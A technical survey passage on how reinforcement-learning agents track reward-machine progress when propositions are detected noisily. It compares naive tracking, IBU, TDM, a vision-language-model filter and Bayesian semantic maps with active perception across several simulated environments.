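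The network for Traffic Light and Kitchen has an encoder with two hidden layers of 64 units, a recurrent layer of 64 units and a linear output layer. For Colour Matching, Li and colleagues split the network into two parts. One part predicts the propositions at each step, and a recurrent part combines these predictions with the observations to produce the belief. They found that this works well with limited data, because the network can also learn from the labels of individual propositions.

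They did not train a network for Gold Mining because the agent sees its own cell and the gold never moves, so the true machine states in the training data would have revealed where the gold is. In that environment, "TDM" means first-visit updating with the robot's fixed probabilities.

The main drawback of TDM is that each network works for only one reward machine, because its outputs are that machine's states. Kitchen has nine states, eight for the possible sets of finished chores and one for having left the house. A new task has different states and requires a new network. The old training episodes may still be usable if their true labels were stored, since a program can run the new machine over those labels to compute its states without further annotation. This helps only if the episodes reach the later stages of the new task, and an agent that acts at random seldom gets that far. Li and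 colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that some transitions may be too rare in the data for the network to learn to recognise them.

### A filter that knows the error rates and the stages

*RM-VLM* updates step by step, as IBU does, but also uses knowledge about the detector and the task. It stores this knowledge in the matrix C introduced earlier, a "transition-emission matrix" whose entry for each true label σ and detector report σ̃ is the product P(σ̃ | σ) P(σ | u).

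The factor P(σ̃ | σ) is the product of the probabilities of the detector's reports on each proposition. The filter computes each probability from the detector's true-positive rate if the proposition is true in σ, and from its false-positive rate if it is false. The researchers estimate these rates by comparing the detector's output with the true labels on a set of trajectories.

The factor P(σ | u) is the prior for each label when the machine is in state u. To build it, a language model first sorts the propositions into two kinds. A lasting proposition, such as "the drawer is open", stays true until something changes it. A momentary one, such as "the agent picked up a red object", holds for a single step. For each lasting proposition and each machine state, the language model then answers two questions: is the proposition true when the machine arrives in this state, and can a single action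 change it at the next step? The answers determine the probability that the proposition is true:

| | An action can change it | No action can change it |
|---|---|---|
| True on arrival | 1 − ε | 1 |
| False on arrival | ε | 0 |

In the drawer-and-window environment, ε is 0.005. Momentary propositions count as false but changeable in every state. The language model also lists which of them can occur together, and all other combinations get a probability of 0. Its priors matched the experts' priors in 119 of 120 trials, but the researchers used the experts' priors to train their policies.

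Finally, the reward machine itself includes physical preconditions. The language model receives a description of the environment with facts such as "the drawer must be unlocked before it can be opened". It then adds a separate stage for unlocking the drawer, even if the task is only to open it.

Take a robot that has to open a drawer, which starts out closed and locked. The machine has the states "locked", "unlocked" and "open". The detector for "open" has a true-positive rate of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.33, close to the measured values. For "unlocked", the rates are 0.98 and 0.01. In the first image, the detector wrongly reports that the drawer is open, and correctly does not report that it is unlocked. Starting from "locked", the filter computes:

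| True label | Prior in "locked" | Probability of this report | Weight | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| { } | 0.995 | 0.99 × 0.33 = 0.327 | 0.325 | locked |
| {unlocked} | 0.005 | 0.02 × 0.33 = 0.007 | 0.00003 | unlocked |
| any label with "open" | 0 | – | 0 | – |

After rescaling, the belief assigns a probability of 0.9999 to "locked" and 0 to "open". If the robot goes on seeing the same image with the same false report, the probability of "open" stays below one in a million because the lock detector keeps contradicting it.

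Without the precondition, the machine would have only the states "closed" and "open". After the same report, the belief in "open" would be 0.014, since "open" would have a weight of 0.005 × 0.90 and "closed" a weight of 0.995 × 0.33. IBU would do much worse, because a single false report would give it a belief of 0.56 that the task was complete. The drawer was open in 32% of the images in the data, and with this prior a report of "open" is correct 56% of the time. Naive tracking would record success immediately. With the precondition, naive tracking would also avoid this error, since the machine has no transition from "locked" for the label {open}.

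The filter's prior can rule out combinations of propositions, such as a colour without a shape, and it connects each label to the current stage of the task. This connection lets the agent lower its belief that it has made progress. Suppose that, in the machine without the precondition, the next image produces no report of "open". An open drawer would have stayed open and probably triggered another report, so the belief in "open" falls from 0.014 to 0.003.

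But the filter still assumes that the detector's errors are independent from one image to the next. Suppose the robot has unlocked the drawer, so the precondition no longer rules out "open", and the detector keeps mistaking the closed drawer for an open one. The filter's belief in "open" rises from 0.014 after one image to 0.55 after five and 0.96 after eight. If the errors were independent, five false reports in a row would have a probability of only 0.33⁵ = 0.4%, so the filter treats them as strong evidence that the drawer is open. But if the detector always makes the same mistake from this viewpoint, five reports provide no more evidence than one. The labelling procedure can also create such runs of errors, because the vision-language model labelled only every tenth image in this environment and the researchers interpolated the labels in between.

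The same weakness appears at the coffee cell. "At a coffee machine" is a momentary proposition with the same prior in u₀ and u₁, so a second reading gives no information about which state the reward machine was in before. The filter therefore gives exactly IBU's answers, 0.878 and 0.651. It also assumes that the detector's errors for different propositions are independent given the true label, although poor lighting could cause several errors at once.

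Incorrect preconditions can also cause errors, because no amount of evidence can overcome a prior of 0. If somebody had locked the drawer while it was open, the filter would reject every correct report of "open" until the robot unlocked the drawer.

### Data, reuse and unfamiliar situations

The three remedies require different knowledge in advance:

| | First-visit updating | TDM | *RM-VLM* filter |
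|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | a probability for each place, and a way to recognise places | many histories with true machine states | two error rates per proposition, a label prior and physical rules |
| What a new task with the same propositions requires | a check that skipping visits is still valid | a new network | a new machine and a new prior |
| Belief after two positive coffee readings | 0.651 | 0.651 or 0.995, depending on the training data | 0.878 |

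The filter is the easiest method to move to a new task because the detector and its error rates stay the same, and a language model can write the new reward machine and prior. Five propositions have only ten error rates, and a small set of labelled trajectories is enough to estimate them. A general vision-language model can also serve as the detector, since it can answer questions such as whether a drawer is open. TDM needs outputs for the states of a particular reward machine, which no general vision-language model comes with.

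All three can fail when a trained policy behaves differently from the one that produced the data. For TDM, the target Pr(u_t | h_t) is the same whichever policy led to the history. But Li and colleagues note that minimising the loss makes the network correct only for histories that occur in training. If an agent acting at random reaches the last stage in one episode out of a thousand, 2,000 episodes contain about two examples of it. A trained agent reaches that stage almost every time, and the network's output there is likely to be unreliable. In Traffic Light and Kitchen, Li and colleagues removed this problem by continuing to train the network on the policy's own episodes. This requires the true machine states for as long as the policy is learning, which are easy to get in a simulator but hard to get on a real robot.

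The filter uses far fewer numbers that could be wrong, but they are averages over the images in the data. A false-positive rate of 0.33 could mean that the detector errs at random in a third of all images, or that it is always wrong from a third of the viewpoints and never from the others. If the new policy spends its time at one of the bad viewpoints, the true rate there is 1, and the filter will soon assign high probability to progress that never happened. First-visit updating doesn't use such averages, and it counts a bad viewpoint only once. It is weakest when the policy moves into places for which the agent has no probabilities, or places the agent cannot tell apart.

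## How the tracking methods compared in experiments

A tracker that gives wrong beliefs does not always lead to a bad policy, because the agent may learn to avoid situations where the tracker fails. Measuring how much the errors reduce performance therefore requires training agents. Two studies have trained agents with several trackers on the same tasks, one using detectors built for each environment and the other a general vision-language model.

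### Five agents in four environments

In 2024, Li and colleagues compared naive tracking, IBU and TDM in Gold Mining, Traffic Light, Kitchen and Colour Matching. For reference, they also tested an agent that received the true labels and an agent that had a memory of its history but no estimate of the machine state.

In Traffic Light, the agent gets a reward of 1 for picking up the package and another 1 for bringing it home. It can drive forwards or backwards, wait, or make a U-turn. The green and red phases have random lengths. In Colour Matching, the robot car gets a reward of 1 for touching the pillar of the named colour and another 1 for then entering the portal. It gets a penalty of 0.2 for touching a wrong pillar. The colours come from a set of 18 and change in every episode, so the car must learn which name belongs to which colour.

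In Gold Mining, the trackers used the robot's fixed probabilities. In the other three environments, they used neural networks that Li and colleagues trained on the same 2,000 labelled episodes per environment. Li and colleagues then trained the policies with PPO, running each method eight times. Every agent received the true rewards during training, so a bad tracker could give an agent a wrong estimate of its progress but could not cause it to be rewarded for the wrong behaviour.

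TDM nearly matched the agent with true labels everywhere, both in speed of learning and in final return, while the agent with only a memory made little progress. Naive tracking and IBU each worked in some environments and failed in others:

| | Naive tracking | IBU | TDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Mining | digs in a nearby pyrite cell and goes straight to the depot | digs again and again in the same cells | digs in several different cells |
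| Traffic Light | reverses through the intersection, even on red | faces the light and waits for green | faces the light and waits for green |
| Kitchen | enters the kitchen and does the chores | wanders around outside the kitchen | enters the kitchen and does the chores |
| Colour Matching | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

### What the failing agents had learned

The naive agent in Traffic Light found that it could cross the intersection faster in reverse. Its camera then faced away from the light, so the detector had to estimate the colour without seeing it. The light was usually not red, and naive tracking always uses the more likely value, so the tracked state recorded no violation. During training, the agent received the penalty only after it reached home. The tracked state did not link the penalty to the crossing, which probably made the connection hard to learn.

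Li and colleagues kept training the detector on the agent's own episodes, but more data could not fix naive tracking. Even a perfectly calibrated detector gives red a probability below one half when it can't see the light, and naive tracking turns that into "not red". IBU keeps the probability, so its agent could learn that crossing without seeing the light is risky.

In Kitchen it was the IBU agent that failed. While it waits in the foyer, its belief that a given chore has been done grows as 1 − (2/3)^t, because IBU treats every step as a new 1/3 chance. For all three chores together, the belief is the cube of this:

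| Steps outside the kitchen | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBU's belief that all three chores are done | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Correct probability | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

After ten steps, the belief is almost the same as it would be in a clean house, so the agent has little reason to go and look, and it never finished the chores.

The naive agent did finish the chores, but its success depended on the probabilities in the task. Each chore had a 1/3 probability of already being done, which is below the cut-off, so naive tracking labelled every chore as not done. This label is wrong for at least one chore in 70% of episodes (1 − (2/3)³), but it sends the agent into the kitchen, where it can see what remains. If the probability had been 2/3, naive tracking would have labelled all three chores as done, which would be true in only 30% of episodes, and the naive agent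 could have failed too.

In Gold Mining, the naive robot usually dug in the pyrite cell that was assigned a 0.6 probability of gold, then went to the depot. It could have learned from the true rewards to avoid that cell, since the pyrite never moves. It probably failed to partly because the tracked state is u₁ after digging up either pyrite there or real gold. The estimates for u₁ therefore mix worthless trips with successful ones, and the pyrite is closer.

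The IBU robot could raise its belief by digging in the same place, while the TDM robot had to dig in several cells to do so. (All four cells in the right-hand column hold gold, so one dig there would have been enough, but the robot could not know this.)

Gold Mining gives the clearest evidence about repeated errors, because IBU and TDM used identical probabilities there and differed only in whether they counted repeat digs. Li and colleagues had already run this test in their 2022 workshop paper, varying the amount of error. They started with probabilities that matched the true contents of each cell and gradually made them less accurate, either by a similar amount in every cell or by making a single worthless cell look like gold. With no error, every method was near-optimal. Naive tracking handled small errors but failed whenever a cell ended up on the wrong side of the cut-off. IBU did poorly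 overall, usually because the robot kept digging in one cell, while the version that ignored repeat digs was much more robust.

The workshop paper also included experiments in Traffic Light and Kitchen. The same two agents failed in these experiments, where the detectors learned at the same time as the policy, without episodes collected in advance.

### Poor beliefs and a good policy in Colour Matching

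Li and colleagues also tested the trackers without a trained policy. They ran each one on 100 fixed episodes from an agent acting at random and recorded the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true machine state, averaged over all steps. A perfect tracker scores 0. Naive tracking gives the true state a probability of 0 whenever it is wrong, which would make the score infinitely negative, so they set a floor of ln 0.01 ≈ −4.6 for each step. A naive tracker that is wrong on a tenth of the steps scores −0.46.

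TDM scored best in every environment, including Colour Matching, where naive tracking and IBU were clearly less accurate. Yet all three led to effective policies there. Li and colleagues suggest this is because of where the errors occur. A pillar counts as touched when the car is within a certain distance of it, and the detector is least certain near that limit. A car that moves at random can spend many steps there, while a trained car can avoid the uncertainty by driving right up to the pillar.

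The trackers in Kitchen and Traffic Light did not lead their agents to any such low-penalty remedy. The IBU agent in Kitchen could have checked by opening the door, for a penalty of 0.05, but its belief gave it no reason to. An error is therefore fairly harmless if the agent can move away from it and has a reason to. This can't be predicted from a belief's accuracy on random episodes, because it depends on what the agent does once it has learned.

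Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2024, as the detector for Traffic Light. They showed it images of the grid and asked for the colour of the cell the agent was in. On the 100 fixed episodes, naive tracking and IBU were nearly as accurate with GPT-4o as with the network trained on true labels. Li and colleagues did not train a policy with GPT-4o.

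### A vision-language model as the detector

*RM-VLM* took that step. The detector was Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, which labelled images from three simulated environments:

- GeoGrid, the grid of coloured shapes, with 8 by 8 cells and six objects.
- OGBench-Scene, the robot arm with a drawer, a window, two lock buttons and a cube.
- MiniWorld-Pickup, a 3D room that the agent sees in first person, where it picks up coloured balls and boxes.

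The agents learned offline from a fixed set of recorded episodes. When acting, they used a small network trained on Gemma's labels as the detector. Unlike Li and colleagues' agents, they learned from rewards computed from detector outputs, so a tracking error could distort both an agent's record of its progress and the reward for its actions.

In GeoGrid, 99.6% of Gemma's labels were correct, and its pickup labels in MiniWorld-Pickup were about as reliable. In OGBench-Scene, the accuracy varied widely between propositions. The last column gives the accuracy of a detector that ignores the image and always gives the more common answer:

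| Proposition | True in | Gemma's accuracy | Always the more common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube in drawer | 17% of images | 99% | 83% |
| Drawer unlocked | 52% | 98% | 52% |
| Window unlocked | 55% | 97% | 55% |
| Drawer open | 32% | 75% | 68% |
| Window fully open | 36% | 59% | 64% |

For "window fully open", Gemma did worse than a detector that always answers no. It reported an open window in 40% of the images where the window was fully open and in about 30% of those where it was not, so a single report is very weak evidence of whether the window is fully open.

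The researchers compared naive tracking, IBU, their own filter and an agent with true labels, with five runs each and 200 test episodes per run. The table gives the share of OGBench-Scene episodes in which the arm succeeded. The first column of results is for an arm that only imitated the recorded behaviour, without any rewards:

| Task | Imitation | Naive | IBU | Filter | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
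| Open: open the drawer and the window | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close+Lock: close both and lock them again | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Cube-in-Drawer: put the cube in the drawer | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Cube+Window: do this and open the window | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The choice of tracker hardly mattered for Cube-in-Drawer, which depends on the most accurate label, but it mattered a great deal for the three tasks that involve the window. On Open, naive tracking and IBU did no better than plain imitation, so their labels and rewards added nothing useful. The filter used the same weak window detector but matched the agent with true labels. It probably relied on the lock detectors, which are almost always right and rule out an open window while the lock is on. The recorded data may also have helped, since an arm that has unlocked the window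 can copy what usually happened next in the recordings.

In GeoGrid and MiniWorld-Pickup, all three trackers came within a few points of the agent with true labels. On one MiniWorld-Pickup task, even the agent with true labels succeeded in only 58% of episodes, so something other than labelling limited the agents. Another GeoGrid test compared agents using Gemma's labels with Ground-Compose-Reinforce, a 2025 method that uses naive tracking with a detector trained on true labels. The agents learned by acting in the environment, and those with Gemma's labels did equally well in the end, since a better tracker has little to correct when the detector is nearly perfect.

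In the OGBench-Scene experiments, naive tracking and IBU used simpler reward machines than the filter did. Their machines lacked the "unlocked" stages, which the researchers had added to support the filter's prior. The gap between 0.59 and 0.98 therefore reflects both a better machine and a better update, and the published results do not separate the two effects.

The learning algorithm also affected success. With the same labels and filter, a different offline algorithm raised success on Close+Lock from 0.53 to 0.92 but lowered it on Cube-in-Drawer from 0.87 to 0.61 and on Cube+Window from 0.73 to 0.47. These differences are as large as many of those between trackers.

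Experts wrote the propositions, reward machines and label priors for all the policies in these tests. The researchers checked the language model's versions separately. When the model also had to generate the propositions, its reward machine was equivalent to the experts' in 114 of 120 attempts. The success rates above do not show how the other six machines would have affected performance.

### Flipping labels at random

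Because Gemma made so few mistakes in GeoGrid, *RM-VLM* also tests the trackers there with artificial errors, flipping the true label of each proposition independently with a fixed probability, both in the training data and when the agent acted. All trackers used the same machines. In the Logic task, the agent must visit all six objects, with red before blue and blue before green. In the Safety task, it must visit a red, a blue and a green object in that order and avoid triangles.

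| Flip rate | Logic: naive | Logic: IBU | Logic: filter | Safety: naive | Safety: IBU | Safety: filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 0.5% | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 2% | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

In the Logic task, an agent that tracked the wrong machine state seldom recovered. At a flip rate of 2%, naive tracking ended up with a wrong state in 46% of episodes, and the agent failed in 45%. At 0.5%, the figures were 15% and 16%.

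IBU's collapse on Logic is more surprising, because the flips are independent from step to step, so the agent's location never causes the same mistake to repeat. The researchers blame IBU's flat prior, which ignores how rare the events are. Suppose the prior gives each proposition an even chance of being true. With a flip rate of 2%, a report that the agent is not on a blue object still leaves a 2% chance that it is. Over 47 steps, the average length of the recorded episodes, these chances add up to a 61% belief that the agent has visited a blue object. The agent stands on a blue object in about 5% of the recorded images. With a prior of 5%, the remaining chance per step is only 0.1%, and the belief after 47 steps is 5%.

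IBU can fail badly when the probabilities it receives are poor, even if errors do not repeat. On Safety, which needs only three visits, IBU did better than naive tracking at the two higher flip rates.

The filter needs the detector's error rates, and overestimating them can be worse than underestimating them. On Logic with a true flip rate of 2%, assuming half or twice that rate changed success by at most 0.02. At 5%, assuming half the rate was harmless, but assuming twice the rate reduced success from 0.52 to 0 because the belief became too spread out for the agent to learn from.

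### When repeated errors matter

Li and colleagues found that IBU can ruin a policy when it treats related labels as independent. Experiments by Parac and colleagues suggest that this problem matters much less. When only the sensors for the first required events were noisy, agents that used IBU with a hand-written reward machine solved the coffee task, the coffee-and-mail task and all three WaterWorld tasks at every noise level. Several differences between the tasks help explain the contrasting results.

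Parac and colleagues' simulated sensors err randomly and independently from step to step, although the true labels are related over time because objects such as a coffee machine do not move. A sensor that falsely detects something in one cell will probably not do so there a moment later, so the main experiments never tested a detector that repeats its mistakes.

**How much belief each step adds.** IBU goes wrong by adding up small probabilities that belong to the same fact, so the size of each addition is decisive:

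| Situation | Probability added per step | Steps until the belief passes 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen: waiting outside, one chore | 0.33 | 2 |
| Gold Mining: digging in the pyrite cell that looks less like gold | 0.3 | 2 |
| OfficeWorld: staying in an empty cell while the coffee sensor is silent | 0.0001 | about 7,300 |

The OfficeWorld figure is for the noisiest coffee sensor in those experiments, which had a sensitivity and specificity of about 0.995. Episodes of the coffee task last at most 500 steps, so an agent can't build up much false belief by waiting.

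In Gold Mining, the episode ends at the depot whether or not the robot has gold, so a wrong belief loses it the whole reward. In the coffee task, a wrong belief often only delays the agent, because it can go back for coffee if it reaches the office without any.

In an additional test closer to Li and colleagues' conditions, Parac and colleagues replaced the random sensors on the coffee task with linear classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. These classifiers always give the same output for the same input, so they repeat their mistakes each time the agent visits the same cell. Agents with the correct hand-written machine now settled at a clearly suboptimal level. This fits Li and colleagues' account but doesn't prove it, because the classifiers also made mistakes about more propositions. The decoration classifier was especially poor, with an average F1 score (a combined measure of precision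 and recall) of 0.59.

The OGBench-Scene results are mixed in the same way. Gemma's errors depend on the image and so tend to repeat, which may explain why IBU did slightly worse than naive tracking on the three window tasks. But the flip test shows that IBU's flat prior alone could have caused this. The filter also assumes that errors are independent over time, yet it reached 0.98 on Open, where accurate lock detectors could outweigh many of the repeated errors.

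The two groups' results are therefore compatible. Repeated errors are dangerous when each look adds a substantial probability, when the agent can easily look again, and when it must act on its belief without a second chance. None of these experiments held a detector's error rate constant and varied only how often its errors repeat, so the size of the effect in other tasks is unknown.

### What simulated tasks can establish

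Simulation makes these comparisons possible because every true label is available, so researchers can score a belief at each step. They can also trace a failure to its cause, as with the agent that waits outside the kitchen. Simulation can't show how often such failures would occur in practice, for example on a robot. Naive tracking failed in two of four environments, but Li and colleagues presented Traffic Light and Kitchen as environments that challenge existing methods, and they chose the probabilities that determine which tracker fails.

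The simulators also gave the agents help that would be hard to get outside simulation. TDM had the true machine states throughout policy training in Traffic Light and Kitchen. *RM-VLM* saved the policy at regular intervals and reported the version with the best true success rate. For OGBench-Scene, this took 50 rounds of 50 episodes in each run, so on a real robot somebody would have to judge 2,500 episodes per run. GeoGrid and MiniWorld-Pickup each used ten fixed layouts, so the detectors rarely encountered anything unfamiliar.

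These experiments did not compare the two most successful trackers, TDM and the filter, with each other. Li and colleagues' comparison predates the filter, and *RM-VLM* does not include TDM. TDM needs the true machine states for training, which a program could compute from the simulator's internal states in the OGBench-Scene recordings. A direct test would show whether a network trained on whole histories can learn to discount Gemma's repeated mistakes about the window, each of which the filter counts as new evidence.

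## Learning where propositions hold and deciding when to look

The trackers in those experiments estimate how far the agent has progressed. When a proposition is a fixed property of a place, such as having a coffee machine, the agent can instead learn which places have the property and work out its progress from the places it has visited. It can also inspect a place it is unsure about before acting.

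### A probability for each place and proposition

In *Task-Oriented Active Perception and Planning in Environments with Partially Known Semantics*, Ghasemi, Bulgur and Topcu (2020) give the agent a map that stores, for each place s and proposition p, the agent's current probability L(s, p) that p holds at s. An observation model gives the detector's error rates, which may depend on where the agent stands, so one look can update the entries for many places, some more reliably than others.

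Let O_T be the detector's sensitivity for p and O_F its false-positive rate. Each report updates the entry by Bayes' rule, with the old entry as the prior. If the errors are independent, the odds after N_T positive and N_F negative reports are

prior odds × (O_T / O_F)^N_T × ((1 − O_T) / (1 − O_F))^N_F

The order of the readings doesn't affect the final probability. With a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1, it typically takes about three readings to raise the probability of a true proposition from 0.5 to 0.99. With rates of 0.5 and 0.4, it typically takes about 225. If the two rates are equal, the readings never change the probability. A detector that is always wrong is as useful as a perfect one if the agent has the correct rates, because it can then invert every reading.

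Because the map stores one entry per cell rather than one per visit, looking at the same cell ten times does not count as ten chances of finding coffee, whereas under IBU it does. An agent that remembers its path can also rerun the reward machine over that path when the map improves, correcting earlier mistakes about its progress.

The update treats the map's entries as independent. An agent that knows there are exactly two coffee machines should lower its estimates elsewhere once it has found both, but this update does not make that correction.

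### Planning on a map that may be wrong

For OfficeWorld, with 108 cells and eight propositions, the map has 864 entries. Each is either true or false, so there are 2^864 possible environments, too many to plan for each. Ghasemi and colleagues plan for the most likely one, in which every proposition with a probability of at least 0.5 is true and all others are false. The labels in that environment are certain, and a linear program finds the policy most likely to complete the task there. The method requires known transition probabilities, so it plans rather than learning by trial and error.

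The agent replans when the map has changed by more than a set amount. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the old and new probabilities with their average:

D = ½ KL(old ‖ average) + ½ KL(new ‖ average)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and D sums the result over all entries. Moving one entry from 0.5 to 0.6 contributes 0.005 to D, while a coffee detection that raises an entry from 0.0185 to 0.651 contributes 0.27.

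The cut-off at 0.5 can discard everything the agent knows. If each cell has a coffee machine with probability 2/108, the most likely environment contains no coffee machines, so every policy has a success probability of 0 in that environment.

The planner in *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments* avoids this by using all the probabilities. It weights each transition of the task automaton by the probability that the next place has the label the transition requires, and computes the best expected return for every pair of place and automaton state. Each step carries a penalty of β, and violating the task carries a penalty of β/(1 − γ), the same as the total discounted penalty for never finishing. A policy therefore has an expected return above −β/(1 − γ) exactly when it has some chance of success.

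This calculation treats a label as if it were redrawn at random on every visit. Earlier planners that kept the original probabilities could deadlock, with the robot waiting forever for a label that would never appear. Here the robot avoids this problem because it is assumed to read the labels of nearby places without error, and it replans whenever it learns one.

Waiting for a label makes sense if labels appear and disappear over time, as they do in *Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Maximum Probabilistic Satisfaction*. That method needs no map. The robot learns a value for each combination of place, observed label and automaton state, so label frequencies affect the values without the robot estimating them. For tasks that repeat forever, the state also records which goals remain in the current round. A label that appears with probability 0.3 at each step takes 3.3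 steps to appear on average. But if 0.3 is the robot's probability that a fixed label is present, then in 70% of cases the label will never appear.

### When a look is worth its cost

Suppose a robot in a larger version of Gold Mining has dug up a rock and believes with probability b that it is gold. The depot is ten moves away, and the rewards are as before: each move costs 0.02, and only gold earns 1 at the depot, where the episode ends. The robot can choose between three plans:

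- Go straight to the depot, for an expected return of b − 0.2.
- First collect gold from a vein it is sure of, which adds ten moves, for a return of 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6.
- Test the rock at a cost of 0.05, then go straight to the depot if it is gold and visit the vein if it is not. The expected return is 1 − 0.2 − 0.05 − 0.2(1 − b) = 0.55 + 0.2b.

| Belief b that the rock is gold | Go straight | Visit the vein | Test first |
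|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.10 | **0.60** | 0.57 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | **0.61** |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | **0.67** |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | **0.71** |
| 0.95 | **0.75** | 0.60 | 0.74 |

Testing is best when b lies between 0.25 and 0.9375. In general, if a test reduces the return by c and a detour reduces it by D, the range is c/D < b < 1 − c/(1 − D). Testing raises the expected return most, by 0.11, at b = 0.8, where the depot and the vein would otherwise have equal expected returns.

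An unreliable test is worth taking over a narrower range of beliefs. With a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, the test is worth its 0.05 penalty only when b is between 0.50 and about 0.91. At b = 0.3, a positive result raises the belief to 0.794, but going straight to the depot is better than visiting the vein only when the belief is above 0.8. The robot would visit the vein whatever the result, so taking the test would only lose it 0.05.

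### Choosing observations for the task

Ghasemi and colleagues first measure how much a plan depends on uncertain entries in the map, rather than computing this value directly. A plan's risk is the difference between its success probability in the most likely environment and its average success probability over all environments, weighted by their probability under the map. In Gold Mining, a plan that relies on the pyrite cell marked 0.6 has a success probability of 1 in the most likely environment and 0.6 on average, so its risk is 0.4.

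The number of steps needed to compute the average exactly grows exponentially with the number of entries, so the agent draws N environments from the map and averages over those. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate is off by ε or more with probability at most 2 exp(−2Nε²), so 185 samples keep the error below 0.1 with 95% confidence. In a test with 64 places, the estimate settled after about 20 samples.

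If the risk exceeds a set limit, the agent stops pursuing the task for a while and gathers information. It builds a tree of possible action sequences up to a fixed length and scores each one on three criteria:

- **Relevance.** The sequence should reduce uncertainty about the propositions that can move the automaton out of its current state. One test task asks the agent to reach one door, or to find a key and reach another door, while avoiding obstacles. At one stage, only the obstacles and the second door matter, so learning where the key is earns no credit.
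- **No side effects.** The automaton should stay in its current state, so that the agent does not break a rule or advance the task while it is looking around.
- **A way back.** The agent should be able to return to where it started.

The designer chooses how much weight to give information relative to the other two criteria. The agent carries out the best sequence, updates its map and plans again.

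*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023), a survey that restates the method, reports what each part contributed in a grid of 64 cells with randomly placed obstacles and a random target:

| Version of the agent | Success | Steps | Plans computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never observes | 0% | 50 | 1 |
| Uses only the latest reading, replans every step | 0% | 38.4 | 38.4 |
| Bayesian map, replans every step | 84% | 21.8 | 21.8 |
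| Bayesian map, replans after a large change | 80% | 22.8 | 14.8 |
| Bayesian map, replans every step, looks around when risk is high | 92% | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| Bayesian map, replans after a large change, looks around when risk is high | 86% | 22.6 | 14.6 |

Most of the benefit came from remembering earlier readings. Without memory, the agent replanned at every step and never succeeded. Deliberate looking added six to eight points without making episodes longer. The divergence test cut planning by about a third but lost four to six points.

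The rule for choosing observations measures relevance by entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits, summed over the whole map. It can therefore favor observations that don't affect the robot's decisions. In the rock example at b = 0.3, the unreliable test removes about half of the robot's uncertainty on average, 0.46 of 0.88 bits, but no result could change what it does next. The risk measure can also fail to prompt a needed observation. When coffee has probability 2/108 in every cell, a plan has little chance of success both in the most likely environment and on average. Because these two probabilities are close, the risk is low and the agent isn't prompted to look for coffee.

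### Learning the map, the machine and the policy together

Joint perception and learning (JPL), the algorithm in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, removes the need to know the transition probabilities or even the reward machine. The agent observes its true rewards, learns by Q-learning, and looks for the smallest machine that explains the rewards it has received. It relies on exploration to take it everywhere and does not choose what to observe.

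JPL keeps a running map, which the agent updates after every reading, and a working map, which it thresholds at 0.5 and uses to label the places it visits, track its machine state and record the episodes from which it learns the machine. The working map stays fixed while the running map changes, so all recorded episodes use the same labels. After each episode, the algorithm compares the two maps by their Jensen–Shannon divergence. If the divergence reaches a set threshold, the algorithm copies the running map into the working map and discards the machine, the Q-values and the recorded episodes that contradicted earlier machines.

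Starting again is drastic, but a wrong map can make the old episodes impossible to explain. In one example, an agent must bring coffee to an office without touching an obstacle, and its sensor wrongly marks the free cell above the office as an obstacle. The agent can reach the office through this cell or through a real obstacle beside the office. The map gives both routes the label sequence "coffee", nothing, "obstacle", "office", but the route through the free cell earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0. No reward machine can give different rewards for the same label sequence. Some errors are harmless, such as confusing coffee with water when the task accepts either.

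The experiments used a threshold of 10⁻⁵, which is so low that a shift from 0.5 to 0.505 in a single entry exceeds it. A shift from 0.9 to 0.99 also exceeds it, so the agent discards what it has learned even though both values are above the cut-off and no label changes. Comparing the labels instead would avoid such restarts.

The main theorem states that JPL converges to an optimal policy with probability 1 under two conditions. From some episode on, the working map's labels must be correct in every place. Episodes must also last at least 2^(|S|+1) × (|U| + 1) − 1 steps, where |S| is the number of places and |U| the number of machine states. For a grid of 108 cells, that is more than 10³³ steps. The OfficeWorld experiments used at most 2,000, so the theorem does not explain their success.

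The theorem assumes correct labels and does not prove that the agent will obtain them. The researchers support the assumption with plots for 500 random pairs of error rates in each of four cases, and every plot converges to the truth. The odds formula leads to a proof if errors are independent, the agent knows the rates and O_T differs from O_F. For a true proposition, each reading changes the logarithm of the odds by an average of

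O_T ln(O_T / O_F) + (1 − O_T) ln((1 − O_T) / (1 − O_F))

This is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it is positive. For a false proposition, the average change is negative. With enough readings of every place, each entry ends up on the correct side of 0.5.

The largest experiment used 75 house floor plans, with five runs per plan. Agents had to go to a bedroom or office and then to the kitchen. The error rates came from a neural network trained on other houses or from a random draw. One group of agents never updated its random initial map.

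| Source of the error rates | Training steps until half the runs succeeded | Average number of map changes |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, sampled every episode | 44,400 | 1.6 |
| Neural network, sampled once | 48,900 | 2.8 |
| Random, between 0.1 and 0.9 | 40,100 | 3.7 |
| Random, between 0.4 and 0.5 | 45,700 | 6.6 |
| No updates | 189,900 | – |

The last row leaves out 12 floor plans where the search for a machine took unreasonably long, so it makes the agents without updates look better than they were. On a harder task, those agents never found a machine.

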